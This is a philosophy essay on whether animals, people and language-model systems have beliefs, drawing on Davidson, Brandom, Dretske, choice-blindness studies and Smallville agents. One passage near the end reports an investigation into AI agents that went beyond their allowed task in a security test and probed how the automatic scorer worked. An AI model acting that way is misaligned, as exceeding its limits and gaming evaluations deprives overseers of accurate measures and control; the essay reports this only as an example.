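Infants and animals don't give reasons, but they act with a purpose. A baby reaches for a cup, and a dog barks at the foot of an oak because it saw a cat run that way. Most people would say the dog believes that the cat is up the tree. Donald Davidson, who discussed this example in "Rational Animals" (1982), denied that the dog has any beliefs.

One of Davidson's reasons was that we can't tell from the dog's behaviour how it thinks of the tree. The oak may also be the oldest tree in sight and the tree the cat climbed last week, but it isn't clear that it makes sense to ask whether the dog believes the cat is up the oldest tree in sight. Davidson thought a belief gets its identity from its place among many others, and he saw no grounds for attributing those others to a dog. Still, this argument supports only the conclusion that we can't say exactly what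 the dog believes.

Davidson's main argument is more general. If Ana thinks she has a coin in her pocket and finds that she hasn't, she is surprised. Davidson held that to be surprised, she must be aware that what she believed was false. She therefore needs the concept of belief, and with it the idea that how things are doesn't depend on what she thinks. He argued that having any beliefs requires this concept, and that creatures can acquire it only by communicating in language about a world they share. Since dogs don't communicate in language, his argument implies that they have no beliefs.

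The weak point in Davidson's argument is the claim that a creature can have beliefs only if it knows that beliefs can be false. Ana needs that knowledge to say "I thought it was raining". But a dog that stopped looking in the oak for the cat after seeing it on a wall would have corrected a mistake without thinking about mistakes. Davidson can insist that this is only a change in the dog's dispositions, but then he needs a reason not to say the same about many of the beliefs that people give up without noticing.

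Hutto and Myin deny that selection can make an animal's states true or false, and they propose attributing a purpose to the dog without attributing a belief. They call an animal's basic directedness at things "Ur-intentionality" and explain it by what the animal's ancestors gained from responding to such things. They hold that this directedness belongs to the whole animal, not to states in its brain.

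Steiner (2019), in *Untangling the Knot of Intentionality*, distinguishes being directed at something from having content. He thinks that directedness is more basic and that content comes with language, whereas most philosophers of mind think that a creature can be directed at a thing only by representing it. He accepts that people can think about electrons, for example, only because they have the word and the concept, which they get from a linguistic community. But a child couldn't learn any words unless she was already directed at things and at other people. Before she can speak, she follows a pointing finger, attends to a toy along with her mother, imitates, and coordinates with others. Steiner argues that none of this requires states with content.

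This lets the practice account explain how children enter the practice. Brandom can accept it, because he distinguishes the "practical intentionality" of an animal that treats something as prey from the "discursive intentionality" of someone who makes judgments. Cash can accept only part of it, because he holds that the norms of reason-giving constitute targets as well as contents. If a lion stalking a buffalo is directed at it without depending on anyone's norms, then some creatures have targets independently of the practice. It would be natural to say that Ana's glance was directed at the water on the window in the same way, and that the practice added only what she took the water to be.

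Steiner's position has its own difficulty, which is that people are always directed at things under some aspect, as when someone looks for the evening star and not for Venus. Philosophers who tie directedness to content say that the content supplies the aspect, whereas Steiner says that an animal has a perspective on things through its activities and goals. This works well enough for a lion that treats a buffalo as prey and a rival as a rival, since it behaves differently towards them. It works less well for the frog and the pellet, because snapping at something as a fly and snapping at it as food are the same activity, so any difference between the two must come from something other than the frog's activity.

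In the 2009 paper, Cash defends his view against the charge that the practice account over-intellectualises the mind by excluding animals and infants. His thesis suggests how the defence can go. According to Cash, the norms of the practice also provide the intentionality that people attribute to creatures that can't attribute any themselves. So a creature doesn't have to give reasons to have a belief. It only has to behave in ways that entitle people who do give reasons to attribute one to it. Ben may say that the cat thinks there is food in the tin even though the cat doesn't know the practice, just as a baby can inherit a house without knowing any law.

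This lets us keep talking about animals in the ordinary way, but it makes their minds depend on ours. Lions hunted long before anyone gave reasons. Cash can say that our norms apply to those lions retrospectively, since anyone who had our practice and saw them would have been entitled to attribute beliefs to them. Similarly, we say that dinosaurs were ten metres long, although nobody used metres then. But on Cash's account the content of the lions' beliefs comes from our practice of attributing them, whereas the dinosaurs' length didn't come from our practice of measuring.

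Cash also made testable claims about animals. He argued that attributing beliefs with definite contents requires a public language. When he wrote his thesis, no chimpanzee had passed a test of whether it could recognize another's false belief, and he was pessimistic that anyone would ever find evidence of this ability in creatures without a public language.

In 2016, Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues published evidence of this kind in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*. They tracked the eyes of chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans watching films in which a person looked for something that had moved while he was away. The apes tended to look first where he would wrongly expect to find it. Critics have suggested simpler explanations of where apes look, and several laboratories have failed to repeat similar results with human infants.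 Cash could also say that the apes were using a contentless label. But if such labels can keep track of what someone *wrongly* takes to be the case, then much of what he thought required public words can be done without them.

This experiment tested whether apes attribute beliefs. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025), Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues came closer to testing whether apes have beliefs. They gave chimpanzees evidence about which of two boxes contained food, and then evidence for the other box. The chimpanzees tended to keep their first choice when the new evidence was weaker and to switch when it was stronger. Schleihauf and colleagues concluded that the animals weigh pieces of evidence against each other. Davidson's followers can still deny that the chimpanzees grasp the difference between what they think and what is true. But chimpanzees seem able to do something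 similar to what Ana did when she gave up a belief because she got better evidence, even though nobody has ever asked them for a reason. They can't tell anyone that they were wrong, as Ana then told Ben.

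## Whether the reasons people give are the causes of what they do

Unlike chimpanzees, people tell others why they changed their minds, and they offer their reasons as explanations. When Ana says she took the umbrella because she thought it was raining, the word "because" suggests that her belief helped cause her to take it. This seems to be a problem for the practice account, which holds that the norms of reason-giving constitute the content of her belief. Norms don't physically act on muscles, so the account has to explain how content constituted by norms could make her arm move.

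### Two reasons, one action

In the 1950s many philosophers would have denied that people's reasons for acting cause their actions. *Symposium on Understanding People* (Pedrini, Millar and colleagues, 2007) describes one of these philosophers' arguments. A man raises his arm to hail a taxi because he has a train to catch. His reasons make sense of the gesture, but he could have had the same reasons and done something else. These philosophers assumed that a cause makes its effect necessary, so they concluded that his reasons weren't causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, Davidson's 1963 paper did most to overturn this consensus.

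Davidson pointed out that someone can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without doing it for that reason. Suppose the umbrella belongs to a colleague, and Ana has promised to bring it back to the office. On the sprinkler morning she then has two reasons to take it, but suppose she takes it only because of the rain. Davidson's explanation was that her belief about the rain caused her to take it and the promise didn't. The difference can't be that only the rain justifies taking the umbrella, since the promise justifies it too. He challenged anyone who disagreed to explain the "because" in some other way.

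Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, thinks that Carl Ginet, George Wilson and Scott Sehon have all met this challenge. Roughly, Sehon asks what goal the agent was pursuing, which we can tell from how she would adjust if circumstances changed. When Ben told Ana about the sprinkler, she put the umbrella back. If she had been trying to return it to her colleague, she would have kept hold of it. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* adds that Davidson's followers can explain such cases only by saying that one reason moved the agent more strongly than the other, and that their opponents can say this too.

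Asking what Ana would have done is a good way to find out which reason she acted on. But something about her that morning must explain why news of the sprinkler changed her mind when news that her colleague was on holiday would not have. The obvious explanation is a state that helped cause her action. Capraru thinks Davidson's argument fails, but he defends its conclusion on the grounds that people often do what they have reason to do. He argues that this would be a staggering coincidence if their reasons had no influence on their actions.

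Causation isn't enough, though. Davidson later imagined a climber holding another man on a rope who realizes that he could save himself by letting go. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused his hand to open and would have been a reason for opening it, but he didn't let go for that or any other reason. The belief and desire must cause the action "in the right way". According to *No Intentions in the Brain* (Kalis, 2019), Davidson concluded that nobody could say exactly what the right way was.

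### What Dretske thinks content explains

Even if a state in Ana's head caused her to take the umbrella, it may not have done so *because of what it was about*. Dretske, who saw little point in believing in reasons that had no effects, illustrated the problem with a brick. A brick made in Hoboken breaks a window, but where it was made has nothing to do with why the window broke. The fact that Ana's state is about rain may be just as irrelevant to what she does. Her neurons send signals to her arm because of their electrical and chemical properties, and the same neurons with a different history would have sent the same signals. The natural-relation account faces this problem too, because it holds that the content of her state depends on that history, or on causes outside her head.

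*It Is What You Think* (Lalor 1997) sets out Dretske's reply, which distinguishes why Ana's arm moved at that moment from why states of that type make her arm move at all. Dretske compared this to a thermostat, in which a fall in temperature bends a metal strip, which turns on the furnace. The furnace came on just now because the room got colder. Bending the strip turns on the furnace and not the garage door because an electrician wired it that way. Dretske called the fall in temperature a triggering cause and the electrician's wiring a structuring cause, and he thought that content belongs among the structuring causes.

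On this account, when Ana was a child, a certain state of her brain usually occurred when it was raining, and so carried information about rain. Taking an umbrella at those times kept her dry, and learning strengthened the connection between the state and fetching the umbrella. The state came to control her arm *because* it indicated rain. On the morning of the sprinkler, spray triggered the state, but this history still explains why the state made her fetch the umbrella.

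This accounts for her error, because it only requires that there was rain in the past. It also meets Davidson's challenge, since the state that indicated rain triggered her action and her memory of the promise didn't. But Dretske grants that on any one occasion, an event with the same intrinsic properties and no meaning would have had the same effect. Meaning explains the standing connection between the state and the movement, but not the movement on a single occasion. Lalor thinks that this concedes too much, and that Dretske concedes it because he treats actions as if they were bodily movements. A woman running from a charging rhino and a woman running the hundred-yard dash may move their legs in the same way, but they are doing different things, and the difference lies partly outside their bodies.

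Lalor is right about the runners, but the example mostly shows that we mention content when we describe what we want to explain. If we ask what got their legs moving, the neurons seem sufficient to explain it. Dretske's concession seems tolerable, since ordinary explanations often work this way. When burnt toast sets off a smoke alarm, we learn something from hearing that manufacturers connect the sensor to the siren because smoke usually means fire.

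New actions are harder for Dretske to explain. If Ana phones a friend to call off a picnic and has never done such a thing before, no past success connected that state to her phoning. Dretske can say that learning connected it to a system that works out what to do from many states at once. But then he needs to explain why the system combines those states in ways that make sense given their contents, and a history of rewarded umbrella-fetching doesn't explain that. The same history also leaves open whether the state means "rain" or "falling water", as Papineau's account did when applied to the umbrella alone.

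### What Cash thinks moves the arm

*Thoughts and oughts* asks how content can have effects if other people's normative judgments constitute it, and in 2009 Cash again defended the practice account against the charge that it leaves content without effects. An answer can be drawn from his earlier thesis, which attributes causation to mechanisms in the brain and content to what a whole person does. A "cognitive map", some structure in his brain, can guide him into town, but it is about something only because of what he uses it to do, just as a chess piece is a queen only because of how it is used in the game.

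Cash also doubts that a brain scanner could ever settle what someone intends. Suppose researchers find a brain state that occurs whenever a man says he intends to wash the dishes. If his favourite film was never on television during testing, the scans fit both an intention to wash them and an intention to wash them unless the film is on. And if he says he intends to wash up one Friday when he is tired and his brain is in a slightly different state, the researchers must decide whether to redescribe the intention or the brain state. Cash thinks they can only go by what the man says and does, so the scans correlate with public evidence for his intention and never with a separate inner item.

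The neuroscience gives him some support. Kalis discusses a 2014 review by Sebo Uithol and colleagues, who looked for intentions in the lateral prefrontal cortex, an area associated with the control of action. They found that its activity keeps changing with what the person perceives, so they could not identify one stable state that starts an action and sustains it to the end. Kalis concludes that talk of intentions describes patterns that extend over time and beyond the brain. If so, Dretske's picture of a single state that causes the arm to move is too simple. But a theory that identifies contentful states with changing patterns of brain activity could be consistent with these findings, and the review leaves open the possibility that something in the brain plays the role of an intention.

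Being irreducible also wouldn't prevent content from having effects. As *Intentionality and Naturalism* points out, nobody can give an exact definition of "shot" or "died", yet John Wilkes Booth's shooting Lincoln caused Lincoln to die. This answers the crudest objection to Cash, that whatever we can't define in physical terms can't have effects, but it doesn't yet explain what effects the content of Ana's belief has.

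Cash argues in his thesis that content makes a difference because people try to live up to the beliefs that others rightly attribute to them. The status of Ana's belief could matter in a similar way to a banknote's status as genuine, which also depends on people's practices. A shopkeeper accepts a $20 bill because of how it looks, and would accept a good forgery too. But Lalor reports an argument by Colin Allen that forgeries buy things only because most bills are genuine and the police pursue counterfeiters. That most bills are genuine therefore helps explain why shopkeepers accept any of them.

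This explains why she put the umbrella back. It explains less well why she picked it up, since she did that before she or anyone else had attributed a belief to her. Also, accepting an attribution means being in a state with content, so we would have to ask how *that* content has its effects.

Cash could improve his account by borrowing Dretske's distinction. Parents and teachers spent years correcting Ana when she said it was raining on dry days or went out in a downpour without a coat. Their corrections shaped her brain so that she now reaches for an umbrella when she sees wet windows. Her neurons explain how her arm moved, and the practice explains why they work this way. The practice would then have a causal role, even in the movements she makes without thinking about her beliefs.

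But only the corrections that people actually made could have shaped her brain. Brandom holds that the norms go beyond anything people have done, because past corrections fit quain as well as rain. Whatever makes the norm concern rain rather than quain had no effect on Ana beyond that of the corrections themselves. So the part of the norm that is supposed to make her content determinate does not influence her arm. Dretske can at least say that rain itself affected her.

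### When people get their reasons wrong

Both accounts might seem to assume that Ana knows why she took the umbrella. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often don't know why they do things. In one experiment, presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked whether it might have had an effect, virtually everyone said no.

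In another experiment, 81 students memorized word pairs, some of which were designed to bring particular answers to mind. Students who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to say Tide when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, learning the words raised the proportion of expected answers from about 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the words as a reason for their answers. They said, for example, that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

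Nisbett and Wilson also asked people who hadn't taken part to guess how various factors would affect someone in these situations. These guesses were close to the reasons that participants gave. This suggested that participants were drawing on the same common ideas about plausible reasons for a choice, and not observing the process that led to their own.

The stocking experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had set an unfair standard, because the experimenters discovered the effect of position by comparing many people, whereas each participant knew only their own single choice. Ben Newell and David Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), argue that the shoppers may have been right to deny that position mattered. They probably looked at the stockings from left to right and preferred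 each new pair if it was no worse than the last. Position would then have affected their choices only indirectly, by determining the order in which they looked.

This defends the shoppers' denials, but not the reasons they gave. Those who praised the knit or sheerness of the pair they chose were citing a difference that didn't exist. In *Verbal Reports and 'Real Reasons'* (2015), Constantine Sandis makes a different objection, that the psychologists confuse the considerations on which someone acts with whatever else influences the action. Position may explain why a woman picked the pair on the right, but she never took it to count in favour of that pair. She may have chosen the stockings because they seemed the best made, and they may have seemed so because of their position.

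Ana's case could be similar. If the umbrella had been hanging at the back of a cupboard, she might not have bothered with it, so the convenience of the umbrella stand was part of why she took it. She wouldn't mention that to Ben, and leaving it out wouldn't make her answer false. To show that people are wrong about their reasons, and not just unaware of other influences, researchers have to find someone citing a consideration that couldn't have influenced what they did.

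### Defending a choice one didn't make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues found a way to do this, which they reported in *Science* in 2005. They showed each of 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Three times in the series, he used sleight of hand and a hidden second card to give them the face they had just rejected.

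Participants noticed the switch at once in only 46 of 354 of these trials, or 13%. Even when the researchers counted everyone who later claimed to have suspected something, participants had detected no more than about a quarter of the switches. The others explained their "choice", and some cited features that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked earrings, but the woman he had really chosen wasn't wearing any, so earrings can't have been what attracted him to her. The researchers called the effect choice blindness. They found few differences in detail, emotion or confidence between explanations of switched and genuine choices.

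The effect found with photographs also occurs with tastes and smells. In *Magic at the marketplace* (2010), Hall and colleagues gave 180 shoppers two jams to taste or two teas to smell, then asked them to sample their favourite again and say why they preferred it. The jars had secret second compartments that let the experimenters swap the samples, and the shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches.

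However, explanations of genuine choices may be accurate even if they *sound* like explanations of switched ones, just as an honest witness may sound like a good liar. The participants also had a photograph in front of them and good reason to trust the experimenter, so some may have forgotten a choice that meant little to them and described what was attractive about the face they saw. People can also detect more switches with help. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the procedure, but for some choices an interviewer first guided the participants through a careful description of how they had chosen. Participants detected 80% of the switches in those cases.

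Even so, these results are strong evidence against the view that people report inner causes when they give reasons. If people read their reasons off the process that produced their choice, they should have had nothing to say about a face they hadn't chosen, or at least have hesitated more. Instead, they appear to have looked at the face and said what could have recommended it, as Ben would if he had to explain someone else's choice. This is close to the claim in Cash's thesis that people attribute attitudes to themselves by the same public standards they apply to others.

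The natural-relation account can accept all this, since it doesn't require that a person can tell which inner state moved her. To say that the man was wrong about the cause of his choice, we have to suppose that it had one, perhaps the other woman's smile.

The results are a bigger problem for the practice account than they seem, even if its defenders can say that the man was undertaking a commitment, not reporting on his brain. If someone showed him how the trick worked, he could hardly keep insisting that he chose because of the earrings. He would take it back, as Ana took back her claim about the rain. The practice itself therefore seems to include a rule that the reason a person gives must be the reason that made the difference. Davidson's causal condition is one of the norms that people hold each other to, so the practice account can't dismiss it as a philosopher's invention.

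The experiments also don't show that most everyday explanations are made up. Ana's explanation passed a test that the man's didn't. She said she took the umbrella because she thought it was raining, and she put it back when she stopped thinking so.

### Living up to the reasons one gives

Choice blindness matters more because people's later choices can change after they give mistaken reasons. In later experiments, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people the same pairs of faces a second time. *Choice blindness and preference change* (2014) reports that people who had accepted a switched photograph became more likely to choose that face and rated it as more attractive. Fumihiko Taya and colleagues independently found the same shift in ratings in *Manipulation detection and preference alterations in a choice blindness paradigm* (2014).

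The group also tried it with politics. During the campaign for Sweden's 2010 general election, they asked 162 people how they meant to vote and had them fill in a survey on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. The researchers secretly changed some answers to favour the other side and asked the participants to explain them. As they reported in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), participants detected no more than 22% of the altered answers. By the researchers' count, as many as 48% were willing to consider switching coalition at the end. But when Andrés Rieznik and colleagues used the method in Argentina for *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), they found no change in how people intended to vote. Their participants were also less confident about altered answers than about genuine ones, even when they hadn't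 noticed the change, so some trace of the original opinion apparently remained.

*False beliefs and confabulation can lead to lasting changes in political attitudes* (Thomas Strandberg and colleagues, including Hall and Johansson, 2018) reports the most informative of these experiments. The researchers altered some of the answers that 140 people had just given about their political opinions. One group only had to confirm the altered answers, while the other also had to give arguments for them. Participants corrected about half the alterations. Later in the session, their opinions had moved towards the altered answers, and they were still different a week later. The change was considerably larger among people who had given arguments. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same pattern.

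In *Mind-making practices* (2015), Victoria McGeer opposes what she calls the standard view, on which people attribute beliefs and desires mainly to discover states that are already there. She thinks people mainly form and regulate their minds to fit shared norms. She compares this to learning chess. A beginner learns to shape her play to the rules and strategies, partly by letting better players correct her. As she improves, she can also see what her opponents are trying to do, because they have shaped their play in the same way. If an opponent's move makes no sense, she thinks that one of them has made a mistake, rather than looking for private rules he must be following. Tadeusz Zawidzki defends a similar view in *Mindshaping* (2013). He argues that people can read each other's minds as well as they do because imitation, teaching and the enforcement of norms have made those minds alike.

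On this view, giving a reason is partly a way of becoming someone who has it. This would help explain why Ana can usually speak with authority about what she thinks, since she can make her statement true by living up to it. It also offers a second explanation of Capraru's correlation between reasons and actions, which is that people often do what they have reason to do because they work at being people who do. This explanation is still causal, but giving reasons affects which reasons people have, as well as the other way around.

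The Swedish experiments fit this view, but they fit other explanations too. The people who only confirmed their altered answers also changed their views, and they may have inferred those views from false evidence, as someone might conclude from an old diary entry that she liked a film. The extra change in the other group could come from living up to what they had said, but it could also come from thinking of arguments for the position, since good arguments can persuade the person who thinks of them. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask some people to write down arguments for a view they know isn't theirs, and others to give the same arguments as their own reasons to someone who will hold them to that view. If McGeer is right, the second group should change more.

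### Shaping a mind and giving it content

Even if McGeer is right that people come to believe and want what they say they believe and want, it doesn't follow that reason-giving is the source of content. A Swede who had opposed a tax, then argued for it because her answer had been altered, had to understand what the tax was before she could argue either way. The experiment changed which of two opinions she held without changing what either opinion was about.

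McGeer's comparison with chess contains the same distinction. She separates the constitutive rules, which determine what counts as a move or a win, from the strategies that help people play well. Without coaching in strategy there would be fewer checkmates, but without the rules there would be no such thing as a checkmate. Choice blindness is evidence that giving reasons works like coaching, but the practice account also needs it to work like the rules.

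McGeer's reply to an objection widens this gap. Her critics ask why people can explain what squirrels do, if understanding others depends on sharing norms with them. She answers that any animal with flexible behaviour has to believe and want roughly what it should, given its circumstances and needs, or it wouldn't survive. This is sensible, but it seems to let squirrels have beliefs and desires before anyone has regulated them. Cash would have to add that squirrels have beliefs and desires only because people are entitled to say they do.

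Shaping may sometimes do more than change a person's mind. Before anyone mentions the film, there may be no fact about whether the man intends to wash the dishes even if the film is on. If his wife asks him and he says that he'll wash up regardless, and then does, his answer added that detail to his intention rather than reporting it. Many attitudes are probably like this, including faint preferences between two strangers' faces, and in these cases giving reasons and answering for them helps to determine the content. But the man can add the detail only because he can already think about films and dishes, and his wife's question doesn't explain how he gained that ability.

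## Artificial systems if content comes from reason-giving

Language models also give reasons when people ask for them. These programs learn from an enormous amount of human writing to continue text, and companies then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. If content comes from the practice of giving reasons, whether a language model believes anything depends on its place in that practice.

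Suppose Ana's phone has an assistant, built on a language model, that receives images of her front window from a camera and controls her skylight. On the sprinkler morning it closes the skylight and displays "It's raining". Ben might treat the assistant as an instrument and read these words as he would read a rain gauge. He might explain what it did by its reasons, saying that it closed the skylight because it believed it was raining and wanted to keep the floor dry. Or he might treat it as a participant that answers for its reasons, telling it that it's wrong and seeing whether it takes back the claim and reopens the skylight. The practice account gives a different answer about content in each case.

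### Words that people read off a screen

When Ben only reads the display, the words on it have derived content, like the note on Ana's door, whether or not the assistant believes anything.

Some philosophers won't grant even that. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, which Hattiangadi co-wrote, argues that the sentences a large language model (LLM) produces would have literal meanings only if the model had the right kind of intentions, and that it lacks them. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, suggests that people make believe that a chatbot's words mean something, and that doing so lets them learn from those words much as they learn from scientific instruments.

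A defender of the practice account can say that the norms for using a sentence apply no matter what produced it. A gauge that prints "Rain" has no intentions, but its printout is wrong on a dry day. The gauge's designers chose that word, whereas nobody chose the assistant's sentence in advance. There seems to be no reason for this difference to matter to Ben, who can check either one against the weather.

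No one is committed to the display, but people can supply that commitment. If a shop uses a chatbot to tell customers its opening time, the shop has told them and is committed to what it told them. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, discuss such cases as proxy assertions, which people make through an AI system.

### Explaining a machine by what it believes and wants

Ben's explanation of the skylight attributes a belief and a desire to the assistant itself. On Cash's view, this belief would have content in the same way as the cat's belief about the tin. Cash denies that anything has original intentionality, so lacking it would not distinguish the assistant from Ana. But Ana also has obligations under the practice, and so far nobody has held the assistant to any obligations.

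In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom reserves original intentionality for communities whose members attribute commitments to one another. If something has content only because outsiders interpret it, its intentionality is derivative. So as long as Ben merely explains the assistant, Brandom would say that its beliefs get their content from Ben's community.

People already explain machines' behavior by citing beliefs and desires when a lot depends on getting the explanation right. In July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents (language models connected to software that lets them act, for instance by running programs) went far beyond what their task allowed during a test of computer-security skills. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, examined why in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It concluded that the agents seemed mainly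 motivated by wanting to understand how the automatic scorer worked, not by wanting to steal the answers. It also attributed to them the false belief that the scorer would check whether they had reached each answer in the intended way. As far as METR knew, OpenAI had built no such check.

This explanation is the kind Davidson described. It cites a pro-attitude and a belief, and the belief is mistaken, as Ana's was. If METR had said only that the agents wanted a passing score, that would not have explained why the agents took so much trouble over how they appeared to have reached their answers.

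METR also met Cash's standards for attributing beliefs better than most people do in conversation, because it had evidence and published its grounds. Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and the team looked there for the agents' reasons, as Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, explains in a summary with the same title. METR warned that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and that some of the activity was missing from its data. But the report explained the agents under investigation to other people, and nobody on the team was asking those agents to justify themselves.

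The practice account doesn't imply that investigators create a machine's beliefs by writing reports about it. Like Ana in the empty house, the agents would have had their false belief even if nobody had attributed it to them.

### Whether being interpretable is enough

For an interpretationist, the assistant is a rational believer if treating it as one makes good enough sense of what it does, and no norms for attributing beliefs are needed. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) use this idea in *AI Wellbeing* to argue that some existing systems have beliefs and desires.

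Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident consists of a language model and a file in which the program records, in English, what the resident observes. The file begins with a short biography, including the resident's goals. The language model picks out the important memories, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen. One resident's biography included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. She met every other resident, invited them all and asked what they would like to do there, and their answers shaped the party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that without the goal there is little to connect these conversations. Dennett made a similar point about patterns.

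Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reach the same verdict from dispositionalism, the view that believing and desiring consist in being disposed to act in certain ways. On Robert Stalnaker's version, to desire something is to be disposed to do what would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Smallville's party planner meets this condition. Some dispositionalists also require conscious experiences. Eric Schwitzgebel, for example, counts dispositions to have experiences as part of what belief is, so a system without such dispositions could be at most a borderline believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that we could know that visiting aliens had beliefs while being unsure whether they were conscious.

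A familiar worry is that this counts too many things as having beliefs and desires. Veit objected that one can usefully ascribe a desire to a mousetrap, and some versions of interpretationism might count a thermometer as a believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention Dennett's answer that ascribing beliefs to a thing must explain it better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact would. This excludes the thermometer, because ascribing beliefs to it adds nothing to an explanation based on how mercury expands.

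In *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022), written before these agents existed, Bridewell is more sceptical of such talk. People say that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, wanted to win and believed that certain moves were strong, and Lee had no other practical way to predict it. But Bridewell says that nothing in the program's structure corresponds to beliefs or desires, and that such loose talk hides how little has been explained. He proposes listing what intentions do for people and then testing systems for each item. For example, people who intend to walk to the bakery stop considering plans that would rule it out, buy only what they can carry home, notice what bears on the trip, and look for another route when the road is closed.

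That objection is stronger against AlphaGo than against the party planner, whose plans persist and change. It also shows that being interpretable comes in degrees. A system may behave enough like a believer to justify one prediction, but then fail to do something else that a person with the same belief would normally do.

*AI Wellbeing* leaves open where content comes from, though. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rely only on the claim that whatever is suitably interpretable has beliefs, not on the stronger claim that having beliefs *consists* in being interpretable. Cash could accept the weaker claim and explain it by the norms of attribution. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also say that the planner's best candidate for a belief is an English sentence in her file with the right content. That sentence has its content because of how people use English. An interpretationist who wants to say that the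 planner's beliefs don't depend on human practices at all has to show that her behaviour would single out the same contents even if we couldn't read the file.

### What looking inside could show

Engineers could open up the assistant and search for the state that made it close the skylight. They might find one that becomes active whenever water runs down the window. On the practice account, this wouldn't settle whether the assistant believed that it was raining, for the reason Cash gave about brain scans and washing-up. To say whether the state stands for rain, falling water or wet glass, the engineers would have to consider what the assistant says and does, and which of these contents people would be entitled to attribute. (A natural-relation theorist disagrees, and would treat such internal representations as the main evidence.)

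Inspection could still change what Ben is entitled to say. Suppose the engineers find that the assistant displays "Sorry, I was wrong" whenever a message contains the word "no". Ben would then stop thinking that it withdraws a claim when it apologizes. He would have learned how it behaves in conversations he hasn't had, such as one where someone says "No, you were right".

The practice also requires that a stated reason be the one that made the difference, so the engineers might refute the assistant's explanation of what it did by examining its internal workings. What goes on inside a machine can therefore be evidence for or against particular attributions. The practice account denies only that anyone could determine the content from the machinery without relying on the norms for attributing it.

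### Brandom on building a speaker out of parts

Explaining what a machine does is easier than counting it as a participant in the practice of giving reasons. In the third chapter of *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), Brandom asks whether the ability to take part in discourse can be broken down into abilities that are not discursive.

Someone who can multiply, subtract and compare numbers needs only a recipe for combining these abilities to do long division. Brandom takes the philosophically interesting claim about artificial intelligence to be that discourse is similar. On this claim, there is a set of basic abilities that something could have without being able to make or understand any claim. An algorithm for combining them would be enough for making claims and giving reasons. Put this way, the claim doesn't require thinking to consist in manipulating symbols, since the basic abilities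 could include telling red things from green ones.

Brandom doubts the claim because speakers who learn something new have to work out which of their other beliefs it affects. Once Ana hears about the sprinkler, she should give up her belief about rain and stop worrying about the washing, but she has no reason to reconsider where Ben lives. With suitable background beliefs, almost any new fact could bear on almost any old one. Fodor illustrated the problem with an invented word, "fridgeon". A particle is a fridgeon whenever Fodor's refrigerator is on, so switching it on makes every particle in the universe a fridgeon. Anyone who can talk can define endless properties like this one, and has to ignore nearly all of them. Brandom finds it implausible that the ability to ignore them could be built from the abilities of creatures that can't express such properties.

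He reasons too quickly from the parts to the whole. Someone who can only subtract knows nothing about quotients, but subtraction is part of the procedure for finding them. Similarly, a combination of basic abilities could include the ability to ignore fridgeons even if none of the basic abilities involved fridgeons.

The chapter also describes training as a different way of getting from simple abilities to complex ones. A teacher relies on how children happen to respond to examples and corrections, and needn't know how to assemble the skill from its parts. Language models seem to fit this description, since no programmer writes rules specifying what is relevant to what. But a trained model runs by doing an enormous number of multiplications and additions, each of which a pocket calculator can do. If such a model participated fully in discourse, it would be an example of what Brandom found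 implausible.

He could say that the arithmetic produces only the model's words, and that these count as claims because of norms that the arithmetic doesn't contain. That reply fits the practice account, but it would apply equally to Ana's neurons, so it gives no reason to think a machine's words couldn't count as claims too.

Brandom was more open to the possibility in his interview with Frápolli and Wischin (2019), *From Conceptual Content in Big Apes and AI*. He saw no reason in principle why computers couldn't be speakers, and rejected Searle's view that they would first have to be conscious. But he thought a sharp line separates speakers from everything else, and that having norms isn't enough to make something a speaker. Chimpanzees may well treat some behaviour as out of place, but speakers must also keep score as Ben did for Ana, tracking commitments and entitlements separately.

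Brandom distinguished the possibility that machines might join our discourse, using words people have already made meaningful, from the possibility that a group of machines might give content to their own messages without our help. He thought the first would be easier, and said computers were already "second-class members" of our community, since we use them to extend our senses. A machine that fully joined in would mean "rain" by "rain" for the same reason that Ana does. Only machines that did the second would have original intentionality, in his sense, as a community of their own. Today's language models are poor candidates for that because they learned from what people wrote.

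In 2018, he thought the biggest technical obstacle was that new information can undermine a good inference, and he wasn't sure neural networks were suited to handling this. The obstacle looks smaller now. A current chatbot that has inferred rain from a wet window will usually drop the conclusion when someone mentions a sprinkler. It is harder to revise conclusions reliably over weeks of work, which people also find hard.

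### Whether a language model can assert anything

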